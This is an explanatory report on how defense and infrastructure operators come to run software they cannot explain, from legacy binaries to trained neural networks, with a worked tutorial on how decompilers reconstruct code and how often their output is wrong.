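# Operating software that no one on site understands, from old binaries to AI model weights

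## What does it mean to understand the software one runs?

Software understanding is the practice of examining a program itself to learn what it can do, well enough to decide whether to depend on it. Armies, power companies and hospitals run programs that other people wrote, and often nobody on their staff can explain how those programs would behave in untested conditions. In this report, an operator is the organization that runs a system and bears the consequences of its failure (US officials say "mission owner"). Some of the software that operators run is old machine code for which they have no source code, and a growing share consists of neural networks that another organization trained.

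The term "software understanding" is recent. In March 2023 US officials brought together specialists from 18 government groups and federally funded research centers for a workshop on the subject, and two reports followed in early 2025. The idea is still not widely known. In the Lawfare podcast *How Our Growing Software Dependence Threatens National Security*, Cedarbaum, Serena and colleagues (2026) discuss an informal survey in which two security researchers asked people they knew what the term meant, and many had no answer.

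### Source code and binaries

People write software as source code, which is text in a programming language, with names, types and comments that help other people follow it. The source code of a pump controller might contain the line `if (pressure > MAX_SAFE) close_valve();` with a comment explaining where the limit came from. A processor cannot execute this text, so a program called a compiler translates it into a binary, which is machine code that the processor can execute. In the binary, the line becomes a few instructions that fetch a number from memory, compare it with, say, 850, and jump to another place in the code if the number is larger. The comment is gone, the names usually are too, and nothing marks 850 as a pressure. Firmware is a binary stored in a device, such as an engine controller or a satellite modem.

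### Neural networks

A neural network consists mostly of numbers called weights. A fairly short piece of ordinary code multiplies inputs by these weights and adds the results. For example, a unit with two inputs and the weights 0.5 and −1 computes 0.5 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 1 for the inputs 4 and 1, and passes the 1 on to other units. For the inputs 1 and 4, the sum is −3.5, and under a common rule that replaces negative sums with 0, the unit passes on 0. The 1 and the 0 are activations, internal numbers that the network computes anew for each input, using the same weights. Large language models have billions of weights or more, in many layers of units that feed one another.

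To train a network, engineers usually start with random weights, run the network on some examples, measure how far its output is from the desired output, and let an algorithm shift each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. They repeat these steps, a great many times for a large model. The engineers choose the network's layout, the data and the measure of error, but the algorithm sets the individual weights, and the engineers generally could not explain what a given weight is for.

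### Two definitions

The broader of the two official definitions comes from *Closing the Software Understanding Gap* (2025), published by four US government bodies: the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's office for research and engineering (OUSD R&E) and the National Security Agency (NSA). The paper defines software understanding as the practice of building and assessing software-controlled systems to verify that they function, and are safe and secure, in all conditions, whether normal, abnormal or hostile. Including hostile conditions is important because attackers look for the inputs that no sensible user would supply.

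Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory best known for nuclear weapons work, published the narrower definition two months later. *The National Need for Software Understanding* (Ghormley, Amon and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding software as discovering its behavior, both observed and possible, by analyzing "the software artifact itself" well enough to answer a given question. The paper calls this practice "socio-cognitive", meaning that it has to end with people who grasp what the software might do and can explain it to whoever decides about the risk, so a correct verdict from a tool is not enough if nobody can follow it.

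Sandia's definition is the more useful one for an operator, for two reasons. First, it is relative to a question, so an operator can understand a program well enough for one purpose without understanding most of it. Second, it focuses on the artifact that actually runs. Source code expresses what the developers intended, and a binary can depart from it. Ghormley and colleagues recount how Ken Thompson demonstrated this in the 1980s. He altered a compiler so that it inserted a secret way past the password check into the Unix login program. The instructions for doing so appeared in neither the login program's source nor the compiler's, so a complete audit of the source would have found nothing. In *Tackling the National Gap in Software Understanding*, CISA officials Butera and Lai have since asked manufacturers to design software so that outsiders can scrutinize the artifacts as well as the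 source.

The word "verify" in the agencies' definition sets an ambitious goal. SUNS, the initiative that held the 2023 workshop, uses almost the same definition in its material for a 2025 forum but writes "verify or characterize". Characterizing a system means describing what it does, including its shortcomings, without having to establish that it meets a requirement. This is a more realistic goal for most existing software.

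As written, both definitions cover neural networks. The four agencies list AI systems among the software they have in mind, and Ghormley and colleagues include machine learning in theirs. However, the organizers of the 2023 workshop excluded machine learning as an object of study because established research communities already worked on it. The field's most quoted forecast also comes from that workshop. In a quick, informal poll about conventional software only, 13 of 23 specialists guessed that the tools could improve by a factor of 10 to 100 in ten years if every non-technical obstacle vanished.

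### Mission questions

The questions in Sandia's definition have a name. A mission question is a specific technical question about what a program could do, on which the success of the operator's work may depend. Three examples from Ghormley and colleagues:

- Does the control software contain a remote kill switch?
- Under what conditions can the software turn on the microphone?
- Does my guidance software behave differently in different regions of the world?

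According to the four agencies, an onboard computer crashed in 2007 as twelve F-22 fighters crossed the International Date Line on a flight from Hawaii to Japan, and navigation, fuel and communication systems failed.

Vendors cannot settle such questions in advance for everyone, because behavior that one customer wants can seriously harm another. A trucking company may buy a device because it can be tracked remotely, but the same feature endangers a person who must not be found. Existing tools do answer a few of the operator's questions. Test tools that feed a program random inputs can find one that crashes it, antivirus scanners recognize known malicious code, and a digital signature shows whether a file has changed since it was signed. Most of the questions on Sandia's list have no comparable tool.

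### Finding one instance and finding every instance

Ghormley and colleagues distinguish questions that can be answered by finding anything relevant from questions that require finding everything relevant. An analyst who screens files for malware can reject a file at the first malicious routine. Military hackers trying to enter an enemy's system need only one exploitable flaw, but the system's owner needs to know of them all, since a single missed flaw may let the attackers in. Often, which kind of question an analyst faces depends on the answer. An analyst can prove that a program has a kill switch by finding one, but to prove that it has none, the analyst must rule one out for every possible input in every state the program can reach.

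The Volkswagen emissions scandal shows what happens when an organization swaps one kind of question for the other. Regulators wanted to know whether the cars could exceed the emission limits under any conditions, but they could only check whether a car exceeded them during a precisely defined test. Volkswagen's engineers had written control software that recognized the test from the steering angle, speed and driving time, and kept to the limits only then. On the road, emissions reached up to 40 times the legal standard. Cars with this software were on sale from 2009, but the behavior was discovered only in 2014, when researchers measured exhaust in ordinary driving.

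A few tests reveal less about software than about a physical structure. A bridge that carries a light load and a heavy one will carry the loads in between, but with software each input is a separate case. Ghormley and colleagues give the example of a login screen that rejects "Aardvark" and "Zythophile". It may still accept a word between them in the dictionary, because that word could be the password.

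Programs usually have too many possible inputs to test them all. An input of 40 bits has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion, and a machine that tested a million per second would finish in 13 days. But most programs keep data from earlier inputs, so their response to one input depends on what came before. Covering every pair of successive 40-bit inputs requires 2^80 tests, which would take the same machine about 38 billion years. Real programs accept longer inputs and longer sequences. The rarity of a bad input also gives little protection against attack. If one value in a trillion gives access to the system, an attacker who knows that value succeeds every time, because software normally responds the same way to the same input in the same state.

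Analyzing code can do better than testing, because one argument can cover infinitely many inputs, but it also has limits. Suppose a checker could determine, for every program, whether it ever executes a shutdown command. If we add such a command to the end of any program P that contains none, the new program shuts the system down exactly when P finishes. The checker could therefore be used to determine whether P ever finishes, and a result that goes back to Alan Turing in the 1930s shows that no method can do that for all programs. Rice's theorem extends this conclusion to every property of a program's behavior that some programs have and others lack.

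The theorem rules out a method that always succeeds on all programs, but it leaves open methods that succeed on many programs of practical interest. Ghormley and colleagues point to such successes in the car, aviation and space industries. At the 2023 workshop, 20 specialists thought that this kind of impossibility would not prevent significant advances, 2 thought it would, and 3 abstained. In practice, tools can usually show that a behavior is present but can seldom show that it is absent, unless the developers built the program with analysis in mind. An operator whose tool finds no kill switch therefore usually cannot conclude that the program has none.

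### What a good answer looks like

Ghormley and colleagues say that an answer to a mission question should be rigorous, reliable, rapid and repeatable. The four agencies use the same words.

An answer about the software is rigorous if it covers behavior that ordinary testing would miss and comes with evidence identifying the specific parts of the software it is based on. It is reliable, in a narrower sense than the everyday one, if nobody can corrupt it by deceit, whether a vendor with something to hide or an enemy who has tampered with the product. Volkswagen's test results were neither rigorous nor reliable in these senses.

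Rapid means fast enough for the work at hand, which may be hours or minutes. Current practice is much slower. Ghormley and colleagues quote a request from a US operator who wanted assurance, in less than a week, that several interconnected business applications contained no vulnerabilities, malware or backdoors (hidden ways in). An assessment of that scope typically takes several experts more than a year, and even then they could not give that assurance. Repeatable means that the answer does not depend on who did the analysis or when. Today reverse engineers, specialists who reconstruct how a finished product works, do most deep analysis. Each follows their own procedure, and two of them may find different evidence in the same binary or reach different conclusions.

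These standards describe an ideal, and Ghormley and colleagues concede that no one knows how much of it is achievable. They also expect operators to trade rigor against speed and cost, studying a key system at length and quickly checking everything else when a new threat appears.

When operators cannot get such answers, they rely on proxy evidence, meaning grounds for trust that do not come from analyzing the software itself. Examples include a vendor's attestation (its formal assurance that it followed secure practices), the product's documentation, and a software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists the components the product is built from. Testing and monitoring are borderline cases because they involve the real software but show only what it did on particular occasions, not what else it could do.

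Proxy evidence can be offered in good faith and still be wrong. Between 1985 and 1987 the Therac-25, a software-controlled radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses to at least six patients. In 1986 the manufacturer's technical support supervisor wrote that, after careful consideration, the company believed no malfunction of the machine could have caused the damage. The machine's developers had the source code and had reviewed it carefully, but they were mistaken, and more patients died before they found the faults.

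So having a program's source code is not the same as understanding the program. But the source did give the Therac-25's developers a text to return to, which people had written line by line for reasons they could state. An old binary whose source has vanished once had such a text too. At least the people who wrote it could follow its names, limits and reasons, and an analyst who studies the binary today is trying to recover these or something equivalent. A trained neural network never had such a text. People wrote the program that trained it and the program that runs it, and a programmer can read both, but the weights came directly out of training, without a readable version that anyone had written or understood beforehand. Anyone trying to explain what a network does therefore has no original against which to check the explanation.

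## Why do defense and infrastructure operators lose that understanding?

Some operators cannot explain the programs they run because they lost the source code. Others bought only the binary, or have the source but employ nobody who can read it. The remedy depends on the cause. A better contract can secure source code for the next purchase, but it cannot bring back lost code or a retired programmer.

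### Lost source code and missing build tools

Software often stays in use after the arrangements for maintaining it have ended. The supplier may go out of business, or someone may throw out the only copy of the source code during an office move, while the binary keeps running in a pumping station for another twenty years. Even an operator that kept the source may be unable to rebuild the program, because engineers also need the compiler, settings and libraries (packages of ready-made code) that the original developers used, and sometimes a machine old enough to run them. A different compiler can turn the same source into a binary that behaves differently, so engineers who rebuild an old program with modern tools have to check that the new binary behaves like the old one.

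The US Environmental Protection Agency runs a system with known vulnerabilities on hardware that the manufacturer no longer supports, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Identifies 11 Most Critical Legacy Tech in Need of Modernization*. This case involves old hardware rather than missing source code, but an operator in that position can no longer count on the manufacturer for tools, parts or explanations.

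### Old languages and retired staff

The agency's system is on a list published in July 2025 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO reviewed 69 old federal IT systems and identified the 11 most in need of modernization, which support work such as health care, tax processing and national security. Eight of the 11 use outdated programming languages, seven have known vulnerabilities, and four depend on unsupported hardware or software. MeriTalk reported that the youngest, at the Interior Department, was 23 years old and the oldest, at the Defense Department, was about 60.

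Both of the Treasury Department's systems on the list run on COBOL, a business language from around 1960, and on assembly language, in which programmers write individual processor instructions. GAO warns that fewer and fewer people have the skills to support either. The Treasury may have every line of the source code and still be unable to explain what it does. Suppose a programmer once added an exception to a tax calculation for a law that applied for one year. After the programmer retires, the exception remains, but perhaps nobody knows why it is there or whether it is safe to remove.

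FedScoop reports that some of the vulnerabilities on GAO's list cannot be fixed without modernization. But whoever writes the replacement has to know what the old program does, including the exceptions that nobody documented. Only three agencies had documented modernization plans that included best practices, according to ExecutiveGov. The government spends more than $100 billion a year on IT and cybersecurity, about 80% of it on running and maintaining existing systems, according to GAO's *Which Critical Government IT Systems Are Most In Need of Modernization?* (2025).

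### Source code that never arrived

For much military equipment, the buyer never received the relevant information. When the Pentagon orders a weapon system, it generally buys some data rights, which determine how it can use and distribute the intellectual property the contractor created. GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025) found that program staff do not always plan properly for the rights they will need, and that the department struggles to fully review what it receives. None of the five weapon programs GAO examined fully met the department's policy, according to MeriTalk's *GAO: DOD Struggles to Manage Weapon System IP*. Such mistakes are expensive because a buyer can make the rights a condition of the deal before signing, but once the equipment is in service, only one company can sell them.

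The F-35 fighter is the best-known example. The United States operates more than 800 of them, and GAO cites an estimate of $1.6 trillion to sustain the US fleet over its lifetime. The Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps all depend on contractors for approved repairs, and the contractors set the costs and schedules, according to The Maritime Executive's *GAO: Vendor Lock-In and Lack of Data Rights Are Delaying Navy Maintenance*. As of March 2025 the Pentagon did not own an illustrated parts breakdown for the F-35, the drawings that show each part and where it fits. The prime contractor or the original manufacturers also hold the rights for certain components of the Virginia-class attack submarine.

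Source code is intellectual property, like the repair data, manuals and parts drawings in GAO's examples, and a program office that did not buy access to it has to work with the binary. GAO's examples do not cover source code, so we cannot tell from them how much of it the services hold.

### Legal limits on looking inside

An operator that has only a binary can still try to analyze it if the law and the license allow. Software licenses often forbid customers to reverse engineer the product, and copyright law in some countries restricts breaking the technical locks that protect it. CISA, DARPA, OUSD R&E and NSA wrote in 2025 that legal and policy obstacles prevent operators from deeply understanding their software, especially software that reaches them through a supply chain. They named no statute, license or analysis that a lawyer had stopped, so it is hard to judge how large this obstacle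 is.

Russia has demanded access to software details from companies that wanted to sell there. China's Cybersecurity Law, in effect since June 2017, requires a state review of software that might affect national security, whether foreign or domestic. These governments can therefore make such access a condition of entering their markets, while an American program office has to negotiate for it in each contract.

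### Components inside components

Log4j shows that an operator can have full legal access to source code and still not know what it is running. Log4j is a free, open-source library that Java programs use to record error messages. In July 2013 a contributor proposed a feature that would let the library look up outside resources, and the project accepted it in less than 24 hours. But programs often log text that users type, such as a misspelled account name. An attacker who typed the right text could make the program download the attacker's code and run it.

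The flaw became public in December 2021, more than eight years later, and the US vulnerability database gave it the maximum severity score of 10. Over the following year, Chinese state-sponsored hackers exploited it more than any other vulnerability, according to Ghormley and colleagues. They estimate that about 200,000 applications used Log4j. They also cite a more detailed count of some 70,000 applications that depended on it directly and about 175,000 that depended on it indirectly, through other components. In one application, 30 levels of components separated the program from Log4j. The operator of such an application could read every line its vendor wrote without learning that it used Log4j.

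Finding the Log4j library would not have revealed the vulnerability either, because the flaw arose from the interaction of more than a dozen functions. In December 2021, an operator could use a software bill of materials to identify which of its programs contained Log4j, but the same list would not have exposed the flaw in 2014, when it was present but unknown.

### Updates that outrun review

An analysis of a program covers one version, and vendors replace versions quickly, in large part to fix newly found vulnerabilities. Researchers and vendors reported more than 25,000 vulnerabilities in 2022, and the annual number had grown by over 15% a year on average for two decades. Each fix produces a new binary, which often installs itself without the user noticing. AI coding assistants have since also made it faster to write new software.

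In 2017 the Russian military used this channel when it inserted malicious code into a release of M.E.Doc, a popular Ukrainian tax program. The malware, known as NotPetya, spread around the world within hours, crippled companies such as the shipping firm Maersk and the drugmaker Merck, and caused more than $10 billion in damage. According to Ghormley and colleagues, none of the affected companies could have analyzed the update before using it and recognized the danger.

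A single person can do something similar. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the author of node-ipc, an open-source package with over 4 million downloads a month, added code that overwrote files with a heart character on any computer it located in Russia or Belarus. A country at war therefore takes a risk however it handles an urgent update. The enemy can keep using the hole that the update closes until it is installed, but installing it at once leaves no time to check for something worse.

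### Why buying software once looked safe

The four agencies attribute the gap to decades of greater investment in producing software than in understanding it. A better programming language or library speeds up the work of many later developers, and vendors profit when they can ship products sooner. But customers can compare features and prices much more easily than hidden behavior, so a vendor gains little by making a program easy to analyze. Ghormley and colleagues add that ordinary consumers will never pay for the rigor that a weapon or a power grid needs, so mass-market sales will not fund the necessary tools.

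Government agencies do need such tools, but they tend to buy them one problem at a time. A typical project has one to three years to answer one kind of question about one kind of system, and the next project starts almost from scratch. Of 27 specialists polled at the 2023 workshop, 25 said they had made bad design choices in their tools because they had to deliver short-term results. All 27 had waited more than six months for permission to share a tool or a result, and 17 were still waiting.

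The agencies give no totals for the two kinds of investment, so the size of the imbalance is a matter of judgment. They cite an estimate that defective software cost the US economy over $2 trillion in 2022, but that figure includes failed development projects and the cost of replacing old systems. Better analysis could have saved only part of it. Companies also invest in rigorous analysis where it pays. The agencies cite tools from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft as evidence that it can be profitable for selected problems.

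Sandia's history of the subject assigns little blame for this loss of understanding. ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, had roughly 17,000 vacuum tubes but worked on only twenty ten-digit numbers, and its expert programmers could understand its programs completely. By the 1980s programs had grown so large that software projects were notorious for missed schedules and overspending. In 1986 Fred Brooks, a leading software engineer, recommended buying finished software where possible instead of building it. In 1994 Defense Secretary William Perry directed the Pentagon to move from military specifications to commercial standards. The department expected this to reduce risk by lowering costs and making systems more reliable.

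At the time, relatively few outsiders could reach a military computer, and not many people knew how to exploit software flaws. The main public catalog of vulnerabilities recorded 321 in 1999, its first year. But as early as 1972, an Air Force study had concluded that there was no way to certify that an operating system was free of "trap doors", or hidden ways in, put there by its manufacturer. Perry's decision was therefore reasonable mainly because so few people could use a trap door. The spread of the internet removed that protection, while the government kept buying commercial software.

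### A request for clearance within a week

Ghormley and colleagues illustrate the consequences with the real request mentioned earlier, in which an operator wanted several connected business applications cleared in less than a week. The applications came from outside vendors and would run on machines with internet access, and the operator's mission-critical project was ready to start using them.

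The operator wanted to know that no application contained vulnerabilities, malware or backdoors, so the analysts would have to find every instance. The applications exchange data, so the analysts would also have to work out how each one responds to whatever the others might send it. The machines are on the internet, so some of that input could come from attackers. An automatic scanner could finish within the week, but it would detect only already cataloged malware and certain well-understood kinds of flaw.

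Such an assessment would take a team of four experts a year or more, or over 200 person-weeks of work, and still wouldn't provide a guarantee. By then the vendors would probably have replaced the versions the experts had examined. Ghormley and colleagues praise the operator for asking, since the mission did require such an assurance. The operator had not realized how far the request exceeded what anyone could deliver.

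### Questions cut down to fit the tools

They suspect that many other operators have stopped asking. They borrow the term "normalization of deviance" from Diane Vaughan, who studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. It means that an organization gradually comes to accept a practice it should reject, because it has repeated the practice many times without a disaster. Jen Easterly, then director of CISA, applied the idea to software in 2023. She said customers had come to accept products with dozens, hundreds or thousands of defects, although such poor construction would be unacceptable in any other critical field.

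Ghormley and colleagues go further and accuse government leaders and operators of "learned helplessness", meaning that they now ask only questions that the available tools can answer. For example, customers of the software company SolarWinds could check whether an update carried the company's digital signature, but not whether it contained a backdoor. The charge is plausible, but the evidence for it is case studies and the writers' own experience, not a survey of what operators ask. The one-week request is a counterexample. Ghormley and colleagues also say that nobody should blame operators for asking weaker questions when they cannot get answers to better ones.

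A Pentagon report for 2021, which the four agencies quote, found that military exercises seldom exposed troops to realistic cyberattacks because these could interfere with other training goals. The report concluded that this gave troops and their leaders a false sense of confidence.

Sandia's list of mission questions includes whether a program's behavior is tied to particular dates or places. The Air Force learned the answer for the F-22 in flight in 2007, when the International Date Line triggered a failure. The line lay on the fighters' planned route, so no enemy had to find an input that would cause the failure. The agencies' brief account relies on a single 2007 article from the aviation website The Aviationist and does not explain the fault or what tests had preceded the flight.

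### What the 2023 workshop concluded

Sandia National Laboratories' *Synopsis of the March 2023 Software Understanding for National Security (SUNS) Workshop* (2023) describes the workshop that produced the forecast of much better tools. Five officials from CISA, the NSA and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for US nuclear weapons, convened the workshop, and the Department of Homeland Security hosted it with support from Sandia. More than 90 people attended the open sessions. The forecast came from 29 specialists who met separately for three days, all of whom had spent at least five years building software analysis tools. The organizers guess that these 29 made up a quarter to a third of such specialists in the government and its research centers, which would put the total at roughly 90 to 120.

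Of the 23 voters, 13 guessed at a 10- to 100-fold improvement, 5 expected less and 5 expected more. The poll question assumed there were no non-technical obstacles, which include insufficient funding, the lack of a common plan and rules that prevent sharing. Asked what was holding the field back more, 17 named non-technical obstacles and only 4 named technical ones.

This forecast is expert opinion with no measurement behind it. The poll question did not define a tenfold improvement, which could mean answering ten times as many questions or answering the same questions in a tenth of the time. There was also no agreed baseline, and the specialists counted the lack of benchmarks among the field's five most important problems. They drafted the poll questions quickly and voted in a single afternoon. They also had an interest in the outcome, since 25 of 26 said their field needed at least ten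 times more funding. The forecast still has some value because few people know the tools better, but it mainly shows that the specialists did not believe they had reached a technical limit.

### What the government has done since

In 2024 the White House published a technical report on secure and measurable software, and its budget office added software understanding to the cybersecurity priorities for the 2026 budget. In their call for coordinated action on January 16, 2025, the four agencies wrote that software needed investment on the scale of the CHIPS and Science Act, which provided $11 billion for computer hardware research and $39 billion in incentives for manufacturers. An executive order issued the same day added requirements to make software suppliers more accountable. In March 2025 the Pentagon began to reassess how it buys software.

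Ghormley and colleagues considered existing efforts inadequate because nothing coordinated the agencies' work on analysis tools. They recommended that the government make software understanding a national priority, align the rules on sharing, and set up an interagency council with its own budget to direct the research. As laboratory employees, they could only recommend these steps. CISA officials later urged manufacturers to make their products easier to examine, but that appeal is not binding either.

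GAO has continued to press the Pentagon on data rights. In June 2026 it reviewed a plan to reset the F-35's troubled support system. Defence Industry Europe's *GAO report says F-35 readiness declined in fiscal 2025* reports that the plan does not address the program office's lack of access to critical repair data that belongs to the contractors. GAO asked the Pentagon to plan for the risks to such efforts, including access to technical data, according to Defense News' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026). By March 2026, the Pentagon had implemented 14 of the 46 recommendations GAO has made on sustaining the F-35 since 2014.

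## How does a decompiler turn a binary back into readable code?

An operator that cannot obtain a program's source code can still run a decompiler on the binary. A decompiler translates machine code into text, usually in the programming language C, that resembles the original source. The text describes what the machine code does, as far as the tool can work it out, but much of what the programmers wrote is not in the binary.

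Suppose a vehicle controller contains a small C function that switches on an alarm when the speed exceeds a limit:

```c
#define SPEED_LIMIT 120   /* km/h, motorway rule */

struct vehicle {
    int speed;
    int alarm;
};

void check_speed(struct vehicle *v)
{
    if (v->speed > SPEED_LIMIT)
        v->alarm = 1;
}
```

Here `struct vehicle` is a record of two whole numbers, and `v` is a pointer, meaning the memory address where such a record begins. A typical compiler for PC processors turns the function into 13 bytes, shown here in hexadecimal with the instructions they encode:

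```
address   bytes                  instruction
401200    83 3F 78               cmp  dword ptr [rdi], 120
401203    7E 07                  jle  40120C
401205    C7 47 04 01 00 00 00   mov  dword ptr [rdi+4], 1
40120C    C3                     ret
```

The first instruction compares 120 with the speed, which is stored at the address in `rdi`, one of the processor's registers (small internal storage slots). If the speed is 120 or less, the second instruction jumps to the last one, which returns to the caller. Otherwise the third instruction writes a 1 into memory, four bytes after the speed.

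| In the source code | In the binary |
|---|---|
| The names `check_speed`, `speed`, `alarm` and `SPEED_LIMIT` | Lost |
| The comment giving the unit and the reason for the limit | Lost |
| The record type `struct vehicle` | Lost, except that two numbers lie four bytes apart |
| The type `int`, a number that can be negative | Not recorded, but `jle` is a comparison for such numbers |
| The source file that contained the function | Lost |
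| The test against 120 and the setting of the alarm | Preserved |

Some binaries carry debug symbols, a table of names and types that a compiler adds on request, but vendors usually strip them before shipping.

The loss of file boundaries matters more in large programs. Programmers divide their code into modules, such as one file for networking and another for mathematics, and a program called a linker merges the compiled pieces. In *New kinds of tools for maintaining and sustaining software and firmware*, a talk about DARPA programs, Bratus explains that reverse engineers work one function at a time because no automated method recovers these boundaries. A Johns Hopkins laboratory built a tool called CodeCut to estimate them based on which functions call which.

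### Finding the instructions

The decompiler first reads the file's header, which lists the program's sections and the address where execution starts. A disassembler then translates bytes into instructions by looking up each code, but it has to start at the right byte. In `check_speed`, the byte 78 is the number 120, but a disassembler that started reading there would decode 78 7E as a jump.

PC instructions vary in length, and compilers sometimes place data, such as tables of addresses, among the code. ARM processors, common in phones and embedded devices, can switch between two instruction encodings. *Macaw* (Scott, Boston and colleagues, 2024), which describes a binary analysis toolkit from the US company Galois, reports that a single binary often contains both encodings.

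Many disassemblers therefore begin at the program's starting address and follow every jump and call, treating whatever they reach as code. They can miss code that the program reaches only through an address it computes while running. No tool is best on every program. In tests from *Evaluating Disassembly Errors With Only Binaries* (2025), the NSA's free tool Ghidra had no detected errors on a Go-playing program and 1,331 on a chess program, while angr, an open-source analysis framework, had 60 on the Go program and none on the chess program.

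### Recovering the control flow

The decompiler next groups the instructions into basic blocks, which are runs of instructions that the processor enters at the top and leaves at the bottom. `check_speed` has three: the comparison with its jump, the write, and the return. The blocks form a control-flow graph, with arrows showing where execution can go next. Two arrows leave the first block, one to the write and one directly to the return.

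Some jumps have no fixed destination. For example, a program may look up the address of the next function in a table, using a number that arrived over the network. *Statistical Analysis of Executability and Program Equivalence in Decompilation* (2026) warns that the graph may be incomplete if a tool inspects the code without running or simulating it. This matters to an operator looking for a remote kill switch, because programs often use such a table to find the code that handles a network command.

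### Lifting to an intermediate representation

Processors have hundreds of instructions, many with side effects that their names do not reveal. A decompiler therefore lifts the code, which means translating it into an intermediate representation, a simplified form that is the same for every processor. Ghidra's is called P-code. In simplified notation, `check_speed` becomes:

```
t1 = LOAD(RDI)                 the number at address RDI
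CF = t1 < 120, unsigned        carry flag
OF = SBORROW(t1, 120)          overflow flag
t2 = t1 - 120
SF = t2 < 0, signed            sign flag
ZF = t2 == 0                   zero flag
if ZF or (SF != OF) goto 40120C
STORE(RDI + 4, 1)
40120C: return
```

The single instruction `cmp` becomes six statements because it subtracts 120 and records facts about the result in one-bit flags, which `jle` then tests. (It also sets a parity flag, omitted here.) Because every effect is written out, the later stages don't need processor-specific rules.

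Ghidra uses a description of each processor, written in a language called SLEIGH. The description specifies which bytes encode each instruction and which P-code statements the instruction stands for. Engineers can add support for an unusual processor by writing a SLEIGH description instead of a new decompiler. Ghidra comes with nearly 40 processor modules, covering chips from the 1970s Z80 to those in current PCs and phones, according to Botmonster Tech's *Ghidra is the NSA tool that reads compiled software* (2026).

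A decompiler's descriptions of processor instructions can be wrong. The change history of Ghidra (2026) lists corrections to two ARM instructions that load signed numbers, and a fix that restored a PowerPC instruction whose definition someone had disabled by mistake. Before such a fix, the decompiled code could mislead even a careful analyst about what the processor did.

Angr uses a different representation, called VEX, and the commercial tool Binary Ninja has three public ones at different levels of detail. Bratus argues for using several together because different bugs are visible at each level. Memory corruption shows up close to the machine code, while confusion between types is easier to see in a form closer to source code.

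### Following the data

Data-flow analysis traces where each value comes from and where the program uses it. In `check_speed`, nothing reads the carry flag, so the decompiler deletes the statement that sets it. The condition on the other three flags is true exactly when `t1` is at most 120, so the decompiler replaces four statements with one comparison.

The same analysis reveals the function's inputs. The code reads `rdi` before writing to it, and Linux programs for this type of processor pass a function's first argument in that register. The decompiler therefore infers that the function has one parameter. The code also reads memory at the address in `rdi`, so the parameter must be a pointer.

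### Recovering types

Types are harder to recover, because memory holds only bytes and the decompiler has to infer their meaning from how instructions use them. The instruction `jle` indicates a signed number, since the compiler would have used a different jump for an unsigned one. Calls to known library functions also give clues. A value passed to a function that measures the length of a text is the address of a text. *What's new in the rev.ng decompiler* (Di Federico, 2026) announced a database with the parameter types of about 600,000 library functions.

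A wrong type can change the meaning of code that looks fine. If a decompiler treated the speed as unsigned, the value −5 would read as 4,294,967,291, and an analyst would conclude that the alarm sounds whenever the vehicle rolls backwards. *CODEFUSE-DEBENCH* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case of this kind. Angr decompiled a function that tests five signed numbers into code that is easier to follow than the original but wrong for negative inputs. Ghidra's version was awkward to read but correct.

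Liu and colleagues also found that debug symbols raised Ghidra's score for types by 1.58 points on a ten-point scale but did not change its score for code structure. So compilation preserves most of the structure but loses most of the type information.

### Structuring the code

Finally the decompiler turns the blocks and jumps into the constructs that programmers use. A jump back to an earlier block usually means a loop. In `check_speed` a jump skips the write when the speed is at most 120, so the decompiler reverses the condition and places the write inside an `if`:

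```c
void FUN_00401200(int *param_1)
{
  if (120 < *param_1) {
    param_1[1] = 1;
  }
  return;
}
```

This code does what the original did, but it contains no reference to speed or an alarm. The decompiler has named the function after its address and, without evidence of a record, treats the two numbers as neighboring entries in a list. An analyst has to find out where the first number comes from and what the second one controls. If the first comes from a wheel sensor and the second switches on a buzzer, the analyst can rename the function `check_speed` and move on to the functions that call it. The analyst still has to guess the unit, and can't tell from these bytes why someone chose 120.

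When a decompiler finds no loop or condition that fits, it uses `goto`, a jump to another line, which makes the code harder to follow. In *DecompileBench* (2025), angr's overuse of `goto` caused 255 errors when the researchers tried to compile its output. Hex-Rays, the decompiler sold with the tool IDA Pro, had no such errors.

Many different C programs can represent the same machine code, and decompilers differ in which kind they are designed to produce. Most are designed to produce readable code, but DARPA has funded "goal-driven decompilation", which looks for the version best suited to a particular repair. Some newer decompilers are language models trained to write the C code directly.

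### How often the output is wrong

Liu and colleagues at the Chinese company Ant Group and two universities tested five decompilers. They wrote 240 small functions covering various features of C and C++, some simple and some deliberately difficult, and grouped them into eight source files. They compiled these files for four types of processor with different compilers and settings, which produced 640 binaries. Decompiled code seldom compiles as it stands, so they used a language model to fix the errors the compiler reported, in up to 50 rounds. They then ran each rebuilt program and the original, and compared what the two printed.

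With one of the repair models, 445 of the 640 programs that IDA Pro decompiled could run again. Of these, 15 (3.4%) printed exactly what the original printed, 117 matched it in part, and 310 (69.7%) failed. For Ghidra, 470 programs could run again, but 5 (1.1%) matched exactly and 362 (77%) failed.

The decompilers did much better on single functions than on whole programs. In the rebuilt programs where the researchers could record individual functions, inputs and outputs matched the originals in 83.3% of cases for IDA Pro and 69.1% for Ghidra. These figures are compatible with the whole-program results because each program contained 30 of the test functions on average. If each function had an independent 83.3% chance of being right, all 30 would be right in only about 0.4% of programs.

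These results probably overstate the error rate in ordinary code, since the researchers deliberately included difficult cases and the repair model may have added its own mistakes. Results from D-Helix, a 2024 checking tool, suggest a lower rate. It compares symbolic models of the original and recompiled functions, and it flagged 4,515 of about 93,000 functions (roughly 5%) as incorrect, according to *DeCompCert* (2026). *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) reports that the tests also exposed 17 previously unknown decompiler bugs.

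Both studies support working on a few functions at a time, as does an earlier experiment. In *Automatically Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Binary Programs via Partially Recompilable Decompilation* (2022), Reiter, Tay and colleagues could decompile and recompile 70 to 89% of individual functions but only 1.7% of whole C programs.

An error rate of 5% or even 30% matters most when an analyst has to show that something is absent. An analyst who finds a kill switch can check the few lines involved against the machine instructions, but if the analyst finds none, there could still be one in any function that was decompiled incorrectly.

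### Covering many inputs at once

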